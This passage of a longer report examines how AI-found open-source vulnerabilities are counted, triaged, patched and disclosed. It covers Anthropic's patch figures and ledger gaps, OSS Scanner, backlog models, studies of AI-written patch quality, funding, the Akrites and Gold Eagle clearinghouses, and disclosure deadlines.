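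Older reports have also had more time to be patched, so a fairer measure would take the reports sent in one month and count how many had a patch several months later. Anthropic doesn't publish that count, but its totals give a rough minimum for the unpatched share. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 61% of those flaws would still have had no known patch more than five months later. The true share could be somewhat lower if many of the early reports turned out to be duplicates.

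Maintainers seem to patch the worst flaws first. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws disclosed to them, or 14%. That left 22 patches for the other 1,066 reports, about 2%.

Anthropic thinks it misses some patches because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. In remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, the company said it uses Claude to look for those changes. Unannounced fixes do not explain why the later totals are old. The 2 November figures appear to be the latest, since EconoTimes was still quoting them on 30 November.

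### 629 patched or 217 fixed

VulnCheck's November analysis gives a much lower figure, 0.6%, which is the 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger divided by all 37,966 candidates. This understates maintainers' response, because most of the candidates had never reached them. The 217 fixes equal 4.3% of the reports they had received.

The gap between 217 and 629 is a more serious problem because both numbers come from Anthropic. Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" as a patch that landed after the company sent the report. "Upstream" means in the original project, not in products that include its code. The glossary doesn't define "fixed", the term used in the ledger.

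The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 4,866 were marked as disclosed, 217 as fixed and 193 as not yet reported. The other 2,073 were duplicates or withdrawn. Disclosed and fixed entries total 5,083, four fewer than the number of reports on the dashboard, so the ledger seems to include nearly every report. About 412 flaws that Anthropic counts as patched must therefore still be marked as disclosed rather than fixed.

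A publication delay could explain part of this. Anthropic names the project and type of flaw in the ledger only when the disclosure window closes, and it currently waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. If it marks an entry "fixed" only at that point, the 217 would not include patches from late September and October.

Garrity noticed the same mismatch in early September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger only 202 fixes. By November all 421 patches were more than 45 days old, but the ledger still listed only 217 fixes. At least 204 patches are therefore missing for some reason other than the 45-day wait. Anthropic may have extended the waiting period for some flaws, failed to match unannounced patches to their entries or not updated the ledger. It has published nothing that shows which of these happened.

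Garrity also found that the separate list of CVEs had 70 entries while the main ledger had 82. The lists of GitHub security advisories, which projects publish on the code-hosting site, also differed, with 49 entries in one and 77 in the other. These mismatches are signs of poor record-keeping, and Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to prepare the ledger and had not reviewed it enough.

VulnCheck nevertheless went too far when it treated the ledger's 15 additional fixes since September as a sign that repair had almost stopped. The dashboard total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. VulnCheck's own tracker also lists 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, based on advisories, Linux kernel changes and other records as well as the ledger. A CVE entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but the tracker suggests that the ledger is far from complete.

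The real number of patches is probably closer to 629 than to 217, but outsiders can check the 217 more easily because the ledger links fixed findings to named projects. Anthropic could reconcile the two figures by defining "fixed" and dating every counted patch, even when it has to withhold the project's name temporarily.

### Duplicates and reports that arrive too late

Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. (VulnCheck gives both 1,654 and 1,670.) These entries repeat Anthropic's own findings and are the main reason it lowered its totals in November. By then, some maintainers had presumably received reports of the same bug more than once.

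Most of the duplicates probably reached maintainers as direct reports. In October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, but in November it counted only 3,225 direct reports. Adding the 1,654 duplicates gives 4,879, close to the October figure. If the duplicates explain the difference, about a third of the direct reports repeated something Anthropic had already found. The match may be partly coincidence, since Anthropic also removed withdrawn findings, but duplicates could plausibly go unnoticed where no outside firm had compared the reports.

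The sender can remove duplicates with much less effort than the maintainer can, because it has every finding in one database and can group those with the same root cause, as Cloudflare's harness does. A maintainer may have to reproduce two crashes separately before discovering that the same line of code causes both.

Long queues also waste effort when maintainers patch a flaw before Anthropic reports it. This had happened with just 18 flaws, but the ledger contained only 202 fixes at the time, and Garrity expects it to happen more often as findings get older. Such patches should not be among the 629 either, because Anthropic counts only those that came after its report.

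### More good reports, and more work

Maintainers were already tired of AI-written reports before Glasswing began. For a long time, many of the reports Stenberg received were worthless text copied from a chatbot. By May 2026 nearly all the reports to curl were legitimate, but they were arriving as fast as before, according to anderegg.ca's *On curl and Mythos* (2026). This is better for curl's users but can mean more work for the maintainers, because a valid report needs a fix, a test and perhaps a security advisory, while they can close a bad one once they recognise it.

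curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by mid-November, from all sources. One report in the autumn described a flaw significant enough for the team to bring its next release forward by a few weeks, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). The release had to fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities as well. Anthropic can agree on a pace for its own reports, but it can't control how many others arrive in the same week.

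eWeek reported in May that some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. The company admitted at the time that even its relatively slow reporting was adding to the load on an overloaded system. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, has argued that the organisations sending large numbers of reports should help open-source projects triage them, ideally by building on bodies that already support maintainers.

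Others wanted more. Arapov called the AI reports of 18 months earlier "appalling", but found those from Anthropic, including raw model output, as good as people's reports and sometimes better. The improvement is plausible given how quickly language models have advanced. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says their scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. It also cites a message on a Linux kernel mailing list as evidence that maintainers now receive high-quality reports.

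These views are compatible. A project's paid staff may welcome every finding, while a volunteer may dread the next email even if everything in it is correct. A programme should ask each project's maintainers what they want before sending a large batch, and ask again later, because their answer may change after a difficult month.

### OSS Scanner

Anthropic launched OSS Scanner on 8 October 2026 for projects that want findings without waiting for human review. The idea comes from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that has fuzzed important open-source projects since 2016. A maintainer applies through the scanner's public GitHub repository and supplies a configuration file and an isolated test environment with no internet access, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026). Infobae reported 116 applications by the time of the announcement,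 while Root.cz's *Anthropic má bezplatný test zranitelností pro open source software* reported about 240 projects signed up.

Anthropic decides case by case which projects to accept. According to *OSS Scanner*, its guide to the service, it favours established projects that process data from untrusted sources or that many other programs depend on. It also considers how critical a project is to security, how often it is updated and how old it is, and new projects usually don't qualify.

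Accepted projects get an initial scan and a bundle of reports by email. Later scans look for new flaws and ones that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can tell Anthropic which parts to test, which inputs an attacker might control, how the project rates severity and what kind of patches would help. They can also pause the reports or leave. Unreviewed findings have no required publication deadline, but one may start if Anthropic later validates a finding and notifies the project.

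Before the launch, penetration testers checked 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical, in 48 projects. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting. Eleven were genuine but repeated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. For severe flaws, duplicates may take up more of maintainers' time than false alarms. The test didn't measure how the scanner performs on minor flaws, which made up almost all of curl's batch.

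VulnCheck sees the scanner as a way of moving triage from Anthropic to the maintainers whom Glasswing was meant to help. That is a fair description of who does the work, since someone else must check each finding that skips the security firms, and Anthropic gave the shortage of human reviewers as a reason for the service when announcing it. If each took half an hour to check, the 3,225 reports that Anthropic had already sent directly would take about 1,600 hours, most of a full-time working year. The scans are free, but Anthropic does not pay the maintainers for this work.

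curl received the reports as files in one archive, and Stenberg used a small script and a lot of manual work to turn them into 45 separate issues before anyone could assess them. He also had to decide how fast to work through them. When he described the results, the team had not yet analysed another 23 ordinary bugs in the archive, and 11 of the problems it had accepted among the 45 still needed a fix. Stenberg noted that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into, which makes many of them hard to prioritise over complaints from real users.

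The first argument for the scanner is that projects choose to apply for it and can stop using it. Maintainers also know the software better than an outside firm does, so their triage may be quicker and more accurate. The flaws are still there if a project declines to look for them. Stenberg thinks that if curl had not enrolled, other people with capable models would probably have found the same problems and reported them separately. It is easier for a project to deal with one sender that follows its instructions than with dozens of strangers who ignore them.

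Consent is more complicated in a large project. Another curl maintainer, Max Dymond, submitted the application, but the whole team had to deal with the 45 reports. Root.cz mentions the question of whether the developer of a single Linux kernel driver should enrol only that driver or the entire kernel. Enrolling the kernel could create work for many people who had never heard of the application. A project should agree in advance who will read the reports, and Anthropic could ask for those names on the application form.

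Pausing also gives maintainers limited help, because it stops only new reports. They still have the old ones and now know about flaws that others may find. A weekly limit chosen by the project would give them more control than the choice between a full bundle and none.

The scanner therefore suits teams with time to spare, and Anthropic recommends it only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. The volunteer with the image library should probably stay with verified reports. Support from a larger organisation would help more. In August the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, used Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its repositories in three days. According to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, its projects prepared for the scans, and the foundation then began passing the findings to them through its official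 channel. The projects still have to fix the flaws, but they can discuss how quickly to do so with people who know them.

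## Writing, releasing and installing fixes

After a maintainer accepts a report, someone still has to change the code, test the change, release it and install it on the machines that run the program before users are any safer. AI has sped up the writing and some of the testing. There is little sign that release and installation have become faster, because they depend on other companies' schedules and on administrators who may not want to restart machines such as a hospital's server.

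### From accepted report to installed fix

The maintainer first looks for the cause of the flaw, which may be far from the line of code where the program failed. A patch that only blocks the input in the report leaves the cause in place, so an attacker may still exploit the flaw with a slightly different input, known as a variant. A good fix removes the cause and changes as little else as possible.

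Next, the maintainer reruns the test from the report, which should no longer trigger the flaw, and then the project's other tests, to check that ordinary features still work. People write incomplete fixes too. In a 2017 study by Li and Paxson, cited by Lbath and colleagues, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

Many projects support several versions of their software at once, so someone must apply the fix to the older ones too, which is called backporting. The patient-record company may still use a three-year-old version of the image library because it tested its product with that version. If the surrounding code has changed since then, the new patch won't fit, and the volunteer has to write a second one.

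Then the project publishes a release, and distributors pass it on. A Linux kernel flaw reported by an Anthropic researcher shows how long this can take. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the kernel's developers released corrected versions in mid-October 2026, but that Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for millions of servers, still listed their systems as vulnerable on 31 October, with fixes in progress. The fix changed only four lines, but a distributor has to build and test the kernel for every version it supports.

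Installation is often slower still. In large organisations, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines, according to older research that Lbath and colleagues cite. Silent automatic updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. Even among flaws that attackers are known to use, organisations had fully dealt with only 26% in 2025, according to Verizon.

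AI has helped most with the early steps. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Kernel maintainers have accepted every backport submitted from the backporting agent PortGPT. For the later steps, the best evidence concerns automation that predates these agents. Projects accepted 65% of the security updates that one such tool proposed for their dependencies, and 3% broke the build.

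### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Repair work forms a queue. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project accepts ten reports a week and fixes four flaws a week. After twelve weeks it has accepted 120 reports and fixed 48 flaws, so the backlog is:

12 × (10 − 4) = 72

If the team works in order of arrival, a flaw reported at that point will wait 18 weeks, well past the usual 90-day deadline. If a better search produced 20 accepted reports a week, the backlog after twelve weeks would be 192, and the team would still have fixed only 48 flaws. The backlog keeps growing as long as reports arrive faster than the team fixes flaws. If the team raised its pace to match the original ten reports a week, the growth would stop, but the 72 flaws already waiting would remain.

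A long queue isn't always dangerous. If two of the ten weekly reports are serious and the team always fixes those first, no serious flaw waits more than a week, and the backlog contains only minor ones. But someone has to read all ten reports to find the two. The OpenSSL team told Infosecurity Magazine in August that its security inbox had grown from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. In May, Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, described the kernel's private security list as "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting flaws that others had already sent in.

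### A mathematical model of the backlog

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a company with many connected systems. The number of hidden flaws in each system grows as developers change the code and shrinks as people find flaws or remove them by accident, for instance by retiring an old feature. Real findings that need action join a repair queue, and the company can clear only a limited number in each period.

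Let U be the number of hidden flaws in a system, λ the share of them that an ordinary search finds each week, k the factor by which AI speeds up the search, θ the share of findings that need action, and μ the number of fixes the team can make each week. The backlog stays under control in the short term if:

θ × k × λ × U < μ

Dividing μ by the other terms gives the largest speed-up the team can absorb. Suppose ordinary searches in the invented project would produce two accepted reports a week. The team makes four fixes a week, so it can keep up if AI doubles the number of reports. At ten reports a week, a fivefold speed-up, the backlog grows.

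The short-term condition treats U as constant, but U falls as the search finds flaws. If the search found 2% of the remaining hidden flaws each week, starting from 500, and developers added no new ones, reports would fall from ten a week to four after about 45 weeks. The backlog would then start to shrink.

Developers do add flaws, though, so Faghani also gives a long-run condition, that average arrivals must stay below average repair capacity. Once the pool stops shrinking, people can find new flaws only as fast as developers create them, minus those that disappear for other reasons. The long-run arrival rate therefore doesn't depend on k, and a faster search only makes the initial surge larger.

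A project can therefore reduce its workload permanently by deleting code or using a safer programming language. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for memory-safe languages as strong. As Google moved new Android code to these languages, memory errors fell from 76% of the platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025.

Faghani also assumes that a backlog does damage beyond the delay. When a team has more findings than it can triage, it triages them less well, and serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. Unfixed flaws make each system easier to break into, and an intruder in one system can move to those connected to it. Defenders can end a break-in if they contain compromised systems faster than the intruder reaches new ones, but a larger backlog makes that harder.

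Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps and raised the AI speed-up from 1 to 10. As the speed-up increased, backlogs grew and important systems were compromised sooner. Networks with short paths or central hubs fared worse than randomly connected ones. The table shows results for a hub-based network at a speed-up of eight. The risk score weights compromised systems by their importance, so a lower score is better.

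| Change | Backlog per system | Risk score | Steps until 20% of the network, weighted by importance, fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair capacity doubled | 0.330 | 0.657 | 2.4 |
| Links between systems weakened by 60% | 0.883 | 0.828 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 | 2.4 |

Faghani writes in the abstract that in networks with hubs, weakening the links can limit the spread of a break-in more than faster repair does. These results suggest the opposite, but they don't show which defence is better value for money, because the model doesn't include costs. The simulated company lost a fifth of its network within the first three of 70 steps under every defence, so the assumptions were probably too harsh for any defence to make much difference.

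Faghani chose the model's parameters for the simulation and acknowledges that most organisations can't directly observe how much a backlog helps an attacker spread. The stability condition is more useful than the simulated numbers because a team can check it by counting the reports it accepts and the fixes it releases each month.

### How fast fixes arrived in 2026

Anthropic said in its May update that high- and critical-severity bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which is close to wolfSSL's thirteen days. But maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs reported to them. An average of completed repairs leaves out the bugs still unpatched, so the true average was almost certainly longer than two weeks.

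By contrast, Claude Security customers patched 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks. That is about 700 a week, roughly 30 times the pace of the open-source patches that Anthropic was tracking. Anthropic didn't say how many customers took part or how serious the flaws were, so the comparison doesn't show how quickly a typical company works. The figure also doesn't show how many of the patches had reached the companies' users.

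Large vendors also released more patches. One Palo Alto Networks release in the spring contained over five times as many as usual. Microsoft expected its releases to "continue trending larger for some time". Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Later records suggest that Microsoft was right. Lbath and colleagues list Microsoft, Mozilla and Google's Chrome team as vendors that shipped fixes for their own code at many times their earlier rate. For Microsoft, they compare October 2026 with October 2025. Microsoft, Oracle, GitHub, VulnCheck, the Linux kernel and Chrome together account for two thirds of the growth in CVE entries in the first ten months of 2026. The evidence for growth in fixes is weaker for Oracle than for Microsoft, because the review gives no separate totals for the six organisations and a CVE entry is not a patch.

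More patches don't necessarily mean shorter waits. Chrome's median time to fix outside reports was 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system took 16 to 26 days, perhaps because they included better tests or described more urgent flaws. The Zero Day Initiative's yearly median has barely changed in a decade, but its median for the latest quarter was 148 days, longer than the programme's 120-day deadline. That quarter's data covered only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so the figure may not indicate a trend. Like Anthropic's two-week figure, the initiative's median covers only flaws that vendors have fixed, so it wouldn't reflect a growing number of neglected reports.

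The share of reports that lead to a fix is therefore a useful second measure. Lbath and colleagues collected this figure for several programmes, some of which began long before AI models could find flaws.

| Programme | Period | Share of reports fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep (Google's AI agent) | To October 2026 | 94% |
| Project Zero (Google's human researchers) | 2019 to 2021 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz (Google's fuzzing service) | Within 90 days, to 2021 | 71% |
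| FuzzingBrain (AI system) | To February 2026 | 58% |
| syzbot (automated kernel testing) | Within 90 days, 2019 to 2023 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after outside review | To November 2026 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | To November 2026 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | To November 2026 | 5% |

Maintainers fix most reports when they receive a few well-chosen ones, but a much smaller share when reports arrive in bulk. Big Sleep's 94% fix rate covers only 87 reports, while Patch the Planet had sent 2,118. syzbot's bulk reports had the same problem years before Glasswing. OSS-Fuzz is the exception, with 71% of nearly 24,000 reports fixed, probably because projects build it into their daily work. The programmes' reports differ in age and severity, so the way they reach maintainers may not fully explain the differences in fix rates. Still, Anthropic's reviewed reports were five times as likely to lead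 to a fix as those it sent directly, which is some reason to keep paying for the review.

### How good AI-written patches are

If models could write reliable patches, defenders might be able to fix flaws as fast as they are found. The models' results in tests depend heavily on how hard the flaws are and how the testers check the patches.

1Password, which makes a password manager, ran one of the harder tests. For *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), its researchers picked six recent flaws in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome, that took changes in several places to fix. They asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each for 540 patches per flaw, varying the working environment and the instructions. Some prompts deliberately gave a wrong cause or a wrong approach to the fix. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model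 seemed to have looked up the official patch, which left 6,080 to judge.

26.0% of the patches removed the flaw without breaking anything. Another 20.1% removed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input along with malicious input. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

When the prompts contained only correct facts and guidance, 31% of patches were clean, compared with 15% when the prompts were wrong about the cause or the fix. A maintainer who passes on a mistaken bug report can therefore halve the chance of a good patch, but most attempts are faulty even when the report is accurate.

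More than a third of the patches that worked were fragile, because they blocked the attacker's route to the flaw without removing the flaw itself. In Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, attackers could get malicious text to a component that ran it as code. Both models often filtered out certain characters, but a sound fix would replace the component with a restricted one. Keith Hoodlet, who led the research, put the share of clean patches at about 17% once fragile ones are excluded, according to eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*. That is roughly what remains of the 26% if a third of the clean patches were fragile.

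The test was deliberately harsh. After publication, critics told 1Password that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. Results also varied widely between the six flaws, and both developers have since released stronger models. But AI-written patches have often failed on easier flaws too. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 AI-written patches for 64 known flaws in Java programs. Of these, 24.8% passed both the security and the functional tests and 51.4% failed both, so the other 23.8% must have passed only one.

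Even a patch for an ordinary bug can create a vulnerability. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* compared patches by Llama 3.3, a much older model, with those by human developers on more than 20,000 real software problems from *SWE-bench*, which are mostly unrelated to security. Llama working alone introduced nearly nine times as many new vulnerabilities as the developers did. Current models are far better, so that ratio is mainly a reason to test patches for new flaws as well as for the original one.

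Other evidence is more encouraging. Lbath and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 81% to 84% of the real, published flaws in the PatchEval set, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%. Maintainers merged 69% of the patches submitted by one programme, apparently Patch the Planet. In OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair pipeline for partners, engineers later withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes.

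The Defense Factory's 0.53% and 1Password's 53.9% measure different things, because 1Password counted every attempt, whereas OpenAI counted only fixes that had passed the pipeline's checks. A pipeline could reject three quarters of its drafts and still have a tiny withdrawal rate. Engineers also tend to withdraw a fix when it breaks something visible, so a patch that misses a variant of the vulnerability could stay in place until somebody exploits that variant.

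So checking patches matters more than drafting them, and checking is expensive. 1Password paid $2.11 per attempt with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including automatic validation but not the work of confirming that the fix was complete. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each draft (an invented figure), and 26% of drafts are clean, each clean patch costs about $202, of which less than $10 pays for the model. The security company Endor Labs argued in September that better models are making patch review more expensive, presumably because their mistakes are harder to spot.

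A model can do part of the review. On one benchmark, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on about 85% of fixes. If it misjudged good and bad patches at the same rate, and 26 of 100 patches were good, it would accept 22 good ones and 11 bad ones, so a third of the patches it approved would be faulty. Anthropic advised 1Password to run the patched program rather than rely on reading the code, and to keep human experts as the final reviewers. For a maintainer, running the program means trying variants of the original attack and checking that valid input still works. For the same reason, Pesoli and colleagues argue that maintainers' time for review and release is now the scarce resource.

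### Money for maintainers

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million to help open-source maintainers triage reports and repair flaws. The money came from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026). Two bodies linked to the foundation manage the fund. Alpha-Omega gives grants to important projects, and the Open Source Security Foundation develops shared tools and practices.

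The sum is small for the task. An even split among the 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports by November would give each about $18,400, enough for less than five weeks of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. The fund's managers will presumably spend it on fewer projects.

In 2025, Alpha-Omega spent $5.8 million on 14 projects, completed more than 60 security audits and fixed 52 vulnerabilities, according to Linux Foundation figures repeated by Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site. At that rate, the new $12.5 million would pay for about 112 fixes. This measure undervalues Alpha-Omega's work, because audits and testing tools can also prevent flaws that are never counted. Even so, spending the new money the same way would barely shorten the current queue.

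Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund is larger but consists of credits for using Claude. It supports organisations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and repair in ways others can copy, or try to remove whole classes of flaw. When Anthropic announced the fund in August, it planned to begin with a few large pilot grants and had not yet named the recipients. The company had also given $4 million in direct donations to open-source security organisations.

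Credits pay for drafts and tests, which are already cheap. A volunteer can't use them to take a day off from a paid job to review patches. If the pilot grants go to organisations with their own engineers, the credits could still help maintainers, because those engineers can discard bad drafts before maintainers see them. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to pay for review, patches and backports before further searches. They acknowledge that this advice hasn't been tested against public records, but it follows directly from the queue, since more searching adds findings to the queue while review and backporting help clear it.

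The Atlantic Council would go further and have AI developers fund the general health of projects. It points out that attackers also steal maintainers' accounts and slip malicious code into releases, which patching does not prevent. A project with several maintainers and well-protected accounts can handle both problems better.

### Akrites and Gold Eagle

The Linux Foundation launched Akrites on 25 June 2026 to coordinate fixes to critical open-source software. Its 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one, include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Red Hat and several large banks and telephone companies. They promised engineers, expertise or money, and Alpha-Omega provided the first funding. The Linux Foundation (2026) says a shared response team will receive reports, work on fixes with each project and coordinate publication.

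One of Akrites' aims is to spare maintainers duplicate reports. A message on the Openwall mailing list quotes its example of five people reporting the same flaw in a popular library within a week, each describing it differently. Merging those reports would save the maintainers four rounds of triage, but they would still have to fix the flaw, so the engineers that Akrites' members have promised matter more than merging reports.

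Akrites sends fixes to the original project and leaves the maintainers in charge. It takes over as "maintainer of last resort" only when a critical package has no active maintainer. The volunteer who maintains the image library is active, so Akrites could offer a tested patch but could not release it without the volunteer's consent. For abandoned packages, Akrites promises fixes to the latest version, so companies that still use an older version would have to upgrade or find someone to backport the fix.

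JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, wants the founding members to judge Akrites by how many systems install its patches rather than how many it publishes. That is the right test, but it is demanding because Akrites controls neither the software projects nor the machines that need the patches. Akrites was due to begin accepting reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). There seems to be no public count of the flaws it has since helped to fix.

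The Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, the US government's counterpart, on 14 July 2026 under an executive order on AI and security, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The Treasury, Homeland Security and Defense departments run it together, according to the think tank FDD (2026), with the Treasury in the lead, according to The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses*. Gold Eagle collects, checks and ranks flaws that AI has found, then passes the results to vendors, agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. A White House official told reporters that it would keep organisations from wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", according to The Record.

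The clearinghouse works through VINCE, an existing report-coordination platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA uses, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. CISA describes Gold Eagle as adding to private efforts, not replacing them, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

Gold Eagle was already receiving reports when it launched, but there seems to be no public figure for how many flaws it has helped repair. The administration didn't name the participating companies at launch, though Anthropic said it would take part, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same outlet describes another coordination system, Athena, which the security vendor Chainguard set up with Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorgan Chase and others. Akrites promised a single place to coordinate repairs, but a maintainer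 could now hear about the same flaw from all three unless they share their lists.

Luta Security, a consultancy that advises organisations on handling vulnerability reports, doubts that a clearinghouse can fix the main problem. Its *Gold Eagle* argues that the US government and most private organisations still lack basic internal processes for dealing with flaws. Luta sells help with such processes, but the figures on slow installation support its argument. A hospital might receive a warning about its patient-record software within hours, but it would still need to know which servers run the program, who can approve the update, and when those servers can safely go offline.

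## Deciding when to publish details

Users can defend themselves against a flaw only if they know about it, but a public warning also reaches attackers. Whoever finds a flaw therefore has to decide how long to keep the details secret. That decision depends largely on what users could do with the details.

On 23 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind about 70% of websites, warned users about a flaw before they had a patch for it. The flaw could let an outsider run code on some servers, and the project's *News Archive* (2026) advised users to switch off one setting until the next regular release. That release came on 19 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so anyone who followed the advice gained 27 days of protection. An attack required an unusual configuration, which made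 the warning less useful to criminals.

If users can only wait for a patch, publishing details early mostly helps attackers. It also puts pressure on the vendor, but a deadline agreed in advance provides most of that pressure while the details are still secret.

A patch also gives attackers clues about the flaw it fixes. *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship*, by Fastly, a company that delivers and protects websites, notes that attackers routinely compare a patched program with the original within hours of a release. A filter that blocks the attack across a large network gives similar clues, because anyone can send requests and see which ones get through. So withholding the technical write-up after a patch slows only attackers who can't work out the flaw themselves.

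### Faster attacks and likelier rediscovery

AI can do some of that working out. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told AFP that a demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and another month or two to reach criminals' toolkits. He says it now takes hours or days (Khaleej Times, *'Tech debt coming due'*, 2026). But Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable shift in the time from publication to attack in public records, so Daniel may be describing the most prominent cases.

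More publication hasn't obviously led to more attacks. Mosk (2026) found in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that the large firms in Glasswing more than doubled the number of flaws they published, relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The share of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication fell by about two thirds. But most of that fall came from flaws that attackers were already using at publication, so it is weaker evidence of what attackers do with newly published details.

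The danger also depends on which models attackers can use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Anthropic and OpenAI can block requests to turn a patch into an attack and watch for people who try, but they can't do this when attackers run open-weight models on their own computers. Large organisations install patches so slowly that perhaps a tenth of their desktop machines will still be vulnerable when open-weight models reach the level the best closed models had when the patch came out.

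AI also makes it riskier to keep a flaw secret for long, because other people may find it too. The older estimate that others rediscover 5.7% of secret flaws in a year implies that they find about 1.4% in 90 days and 0.5% in 30 days. If AI raised the rate tenfold (an invented figure), they would find about 13% in 90 days and 5% in 30 days. By November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws for which it knew of no patch. Others would find about 64 of these in 90 days at the old rate and about 600 at the higher one.

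### Anthropic's old and new deadlines

Anthropic's disclosure deadline is 90 days for flaws reported before 1 January 2027. If a patch comes out sooner, the company generally waits until about 45 days after the patch to publish full technical details.

For later reports, Anthropic aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity, after 45 days if it is less severe, or when a patch comes out, whichever comes first. It generally holds back the full technical details until 30 days after the patch. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. The company may adjust a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex. It may also publish technical details earlier if they are already public or would help defenders stop an attack.

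Suppose Anthropic finds a high-severity flaw in the medical-image library. The table shows what happens if the company reports it to the volunteer on the last day of the old rule or the first day of the new one.

| Event | Reported 31 December 2026 | Reported 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer doesn't reply: Anthropic contacts a coordinator | 30 January | 16 January |
| No patch: deadline for publication | 31 March | 31 January, or 14 February with an extension |
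| Patch released on 20 January: full technical details | 6 March | 19 February |

Reporting the flaw one day later brings the deadline forward by 59 days if the volunteer has no patch. If the volunteer releases a patch on 20 January, the technical details come out only 15 days earlier. The new rule therefore brings publication forward most when repairs are slow.

A medium rating would move the new deadline to 15 February. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating, so a maintainer can gain 15 days by rating a flaw medium instead of high. Honest disagreement would often delay the deadline too, since maintainers have rated far fewer of Anthropic's findings high or critical than the model has. If attackers were already using the flaw, the deadline would be 8 January whatever the rating, or 15 January with the extension. Even 15 January may be too soon for a patch. Research cited by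 Mosk found that a flaw under attack stays unpatched for a median of nine days and a mean of 34 days after someone detects the attack.

Anthropic promises to share "details publicly with defenders" at the deadline, and separately to wait for a time after a patch before publishing full technical details. It doesn't say how much it would publish about a flaw that still has no patch.

### The case against 30 days

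Maintainers have good reasons to object to the shorter deadline. The median repair in the Zero Day Initiative's records takes more than three months, and a volunteer may have only a few evenings a week to work on one. A hurried patch is more likely to be faulty, and distributors still need time to adapt it. Reports that arrive together reach their deadlines together, so how quickly the sender submits them matters as much as the length of the deadline.

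Supporters of shorter deadlines reply that users are in danger whether or not anyone publishes. If a criminal with a similar model can find the flaw in February, waiting until the end of March to publish leaves users exposed without their knowing it. A shorter deadline also gives large vendors a reason to fix a serious flaw before working on new features, and the extension gives more time to maintainers who are already working on a patch.

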